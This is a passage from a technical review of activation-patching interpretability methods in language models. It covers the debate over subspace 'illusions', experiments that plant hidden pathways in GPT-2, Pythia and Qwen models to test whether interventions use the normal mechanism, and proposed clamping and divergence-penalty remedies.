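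Alternatively, the MLP layer may contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel out, and the patch may separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain nothing learned about name order. They expect such directions in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components, and advise researchers to search the residual stream, where information from earlier layers cannot bypass the patch.

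### Does the test recognize a genuine direction?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and attribute the result to the geometry of activations. They applied the same test to $h_3$, the value that carries the signal in the copying network. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, and the component of the $h_3$ direction along them is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, patching along that component alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects a genuine direction, because 80% of its effect is lost.

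The 80% figure depends on a detail of the calculation. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. If we rescale it, the patch moves the output to 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. The paper states that rescaling would make the loss larger, which appears to be a mistake. But the illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because its readable part also points along $(0, 2, 1)$. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the genuine one, keeping 40% of its effect while the genuine one keeps 20%. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the general objection but not the 80% figure.

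Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$. The test should be more informative in a real MLP layer, which passes on hundreds of dimensions instead of one. But natural activations also vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a large ignored part is a reason to suspect an illusion but doesn't prove one.

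Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of the answers. DAS routinely reached about 85% in their own work on a larger model, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The reply is that several components usually share a signal, and three shifts of 46.7% would be enough to change the answer. Both points are fair, but they concern how much the direction matters, not whether it works by an abnormal route.

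Their more damaging criticism is of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the facts the model stated, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others, so it may have represented only "give the other prompt's answer".

### Planting hidden pathways

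The argument was hard to settle because nobody knew for certain which mechanism the real model had used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding their own hidden pathways to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one of their two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that".

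Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ of an MLP layer somewhere after the point of intervention and computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{u} \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed direction and the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $\mathbf{u} \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $\tilde{x}$ past the threshold switches the unit on, and the unit then changes the logit difference between the two answers.

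Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half responded to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention could trigger them by overshooting. The other half responded to directions in which natural activations hardly vary. The pathways came in four families.

| Family | What the planted units drive |
|---|---|
| Silent | The answer directly, through new units |
| Hijack | One existing neuron |
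| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range |

In the first three families, at least one unit takes a value that it never has on natural prompts. In the in-range family, each neuron's value is within its normal range, and only the combination of values is unnatural.

The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several forms of DAS. To find out which mechanism had produced an answer, they reran the intervention with the planted units switched off. They counted an intervention as a *wrong-mechanism success* if it had originally given the expected answer and the answer flipped in the rerun.

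Optimized interventions used the planted pathways heavily. When DAS searched for a direction on the pronoun task with one of the first three families in place, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, where the natural signal is strong, this was true of at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS optimizes only the output, so its objective does not favour the normal mechanism over an easier route. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that DAS found the normal mechanism.

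### Why distance from natural activations is not enough

Two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from the natural ones did poorly at detecting wrong-mechanism successes in Liu and Chen's tests. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. Liu and Chen scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every family of pathway. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task.

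A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to the natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push past a threshold can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger move. If so, the low scores partly reflect how powerful they made the pathways, and weaker pathways might be easier to detect with this score.

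Distance was more useful when the comparison included failed interventions. The same two distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at detecting interventions in which the pathways supplied most of the margin. A large distance is therefore some warning that a hidden pathway may be active, but it does not help a researcher decide which of a set of successful interventions to believe.

### Clamping later neurons

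Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at the layers after the intervention instead. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of values that occur on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, one layer after another. With the sign chosen so that a positive logit difference favours the answer the altered network gave, the score is

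$$\frac{\max(0,\; \text{logit difference} - \text{logit difference after clamping})}{\text{typical size of the natural logit difference}}$$

Suppose the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and natural prompts typically give 3. The score is then 1, meaning that values outside the natural ranges contribute as much to the logit difference as a typical natural prompt produces in total. Divergence that leaves the later neurons unchanged scores zero. In a small artificial network, distance measures with thresholds low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The clamping test caught the same share of pernicious cases without flagging any harmless ones.

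For the first three families of pathway, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range means holding it at zero, which is nearly the method Liu and Chen used to identify wrong-mechanism successes. They regard these three families as a sanity check.

The in-range family matters most for this test because every neuron stays within its normal range, so clamping has little to correct. A second version of the test first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations. This can change an unusual combination of values even if each value is normal. The table gives the AUROC for in-range pathways.

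| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Fitted surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronoun | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
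| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version is a clear improvement in the larger models, but it does no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. Both versions cover only MLP neurons at the last token, so they would miss a pathway through attention heads. Clamping is also an intervention, so self-repair in later layers can distort the result.

### What happens without planted pathways

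Planting pathways in a network shows what a test can detect, but not how often similar pathways occur in real networks. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the unmodified models and counted successes with a score above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of the successes in any model and task, including IOI in three of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B had none.

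They also tried to provoke the problem with a restricted form of DAS, which cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS found or the main directions in which natural activations vary. If the real signal lies in these excluded directions, any success must come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and no success scored above 1. The model's normal signal probably extends beyond the few excluded directions.

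Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of its 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1, but none of its 206 on IOI did. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20. In these cases, the intervention had driven neurons that are active on natural prompts beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they cannot confirm that the mechanism is abnormal.

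Such cases were nearly absent elsewhere, but this is reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the first three families, but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The interventions were also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised researchers to work, so the results provide little evidence about patches to directions inside an MLP layer, where the subspace illusion arose.

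### Keeping interventions near natural activations

One remedy is to add a term to the DAS objective that penalizes divergence. In the version that Grant and colleagues use, the researcher first works out which values the hypothesis assigns to the patched activation, for example "plural subject, past tense". The average of natural activations with those values, $h_{\text{CL}}$, becomes the target for the patched activation $\hat{h}$:

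$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}) \right)$$

The weight $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the extra term. In the Llama-based model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making DAS less accurate. On an artificial task with ten classes, using only a modified form of the extra term cut the distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that the search had not used.

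This approach needs labels for every variable in the hypothesis, and its target is an average, which need not be a natural activation. The extra term also reduces all divergence, including harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The planted-pathway results support this, since the successes that relied on the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations.

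A more ambitious approach is to learn what natural activations look like. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the residual stream of a Llama model. To correct an altered activation $z$, they mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t = (1 - t)z + t\varepsilon$$

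with $t = 0.5$, and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 small steps. The idea is that the noise hides whatever was unnatural about the activation, while enough of its content survives to guide the reconstruction.

Replacing natural activations in Llama-8B with the diffusion model's reconstructions raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, while reconstructions from a comparable sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20. Luo and colleagues also tested the method on steering, where an experimenter adds a vector to the activations to change the model's style or topic. Strong steering tends to make the text incoherent. Correcting the steered activations with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect, and larger diffusion models trained with more computation did better.

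These experiments did not test whether the network used its normal mechanism, and fluent text is not evidence that it did. The diffusion model processes one token and one layer at a time and is not given the prompt, so it can return an activation that is natural in itself but does not fit the rest of the sentence. In ablation, the correction may also restore what the experimenter deleted, as infill can in a photograph.

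Liu and Chen tried a penalty on later layers instead of on the altered activation itself. While DAS searches for a direction, the penalty measures how far the later MLP activations are from the natural ones for the intended answer. They tested this only on GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, with the first three families of pathway, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually find the normal mechanism when the shortcut was penalized.

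The penalty helped restricted DAS much less, because restricted DAS could not use the normal signal. With a hijacked neuron, for example, its success rate fell from 66% to 17%, but all the remaining successes still came through the planted pathway.
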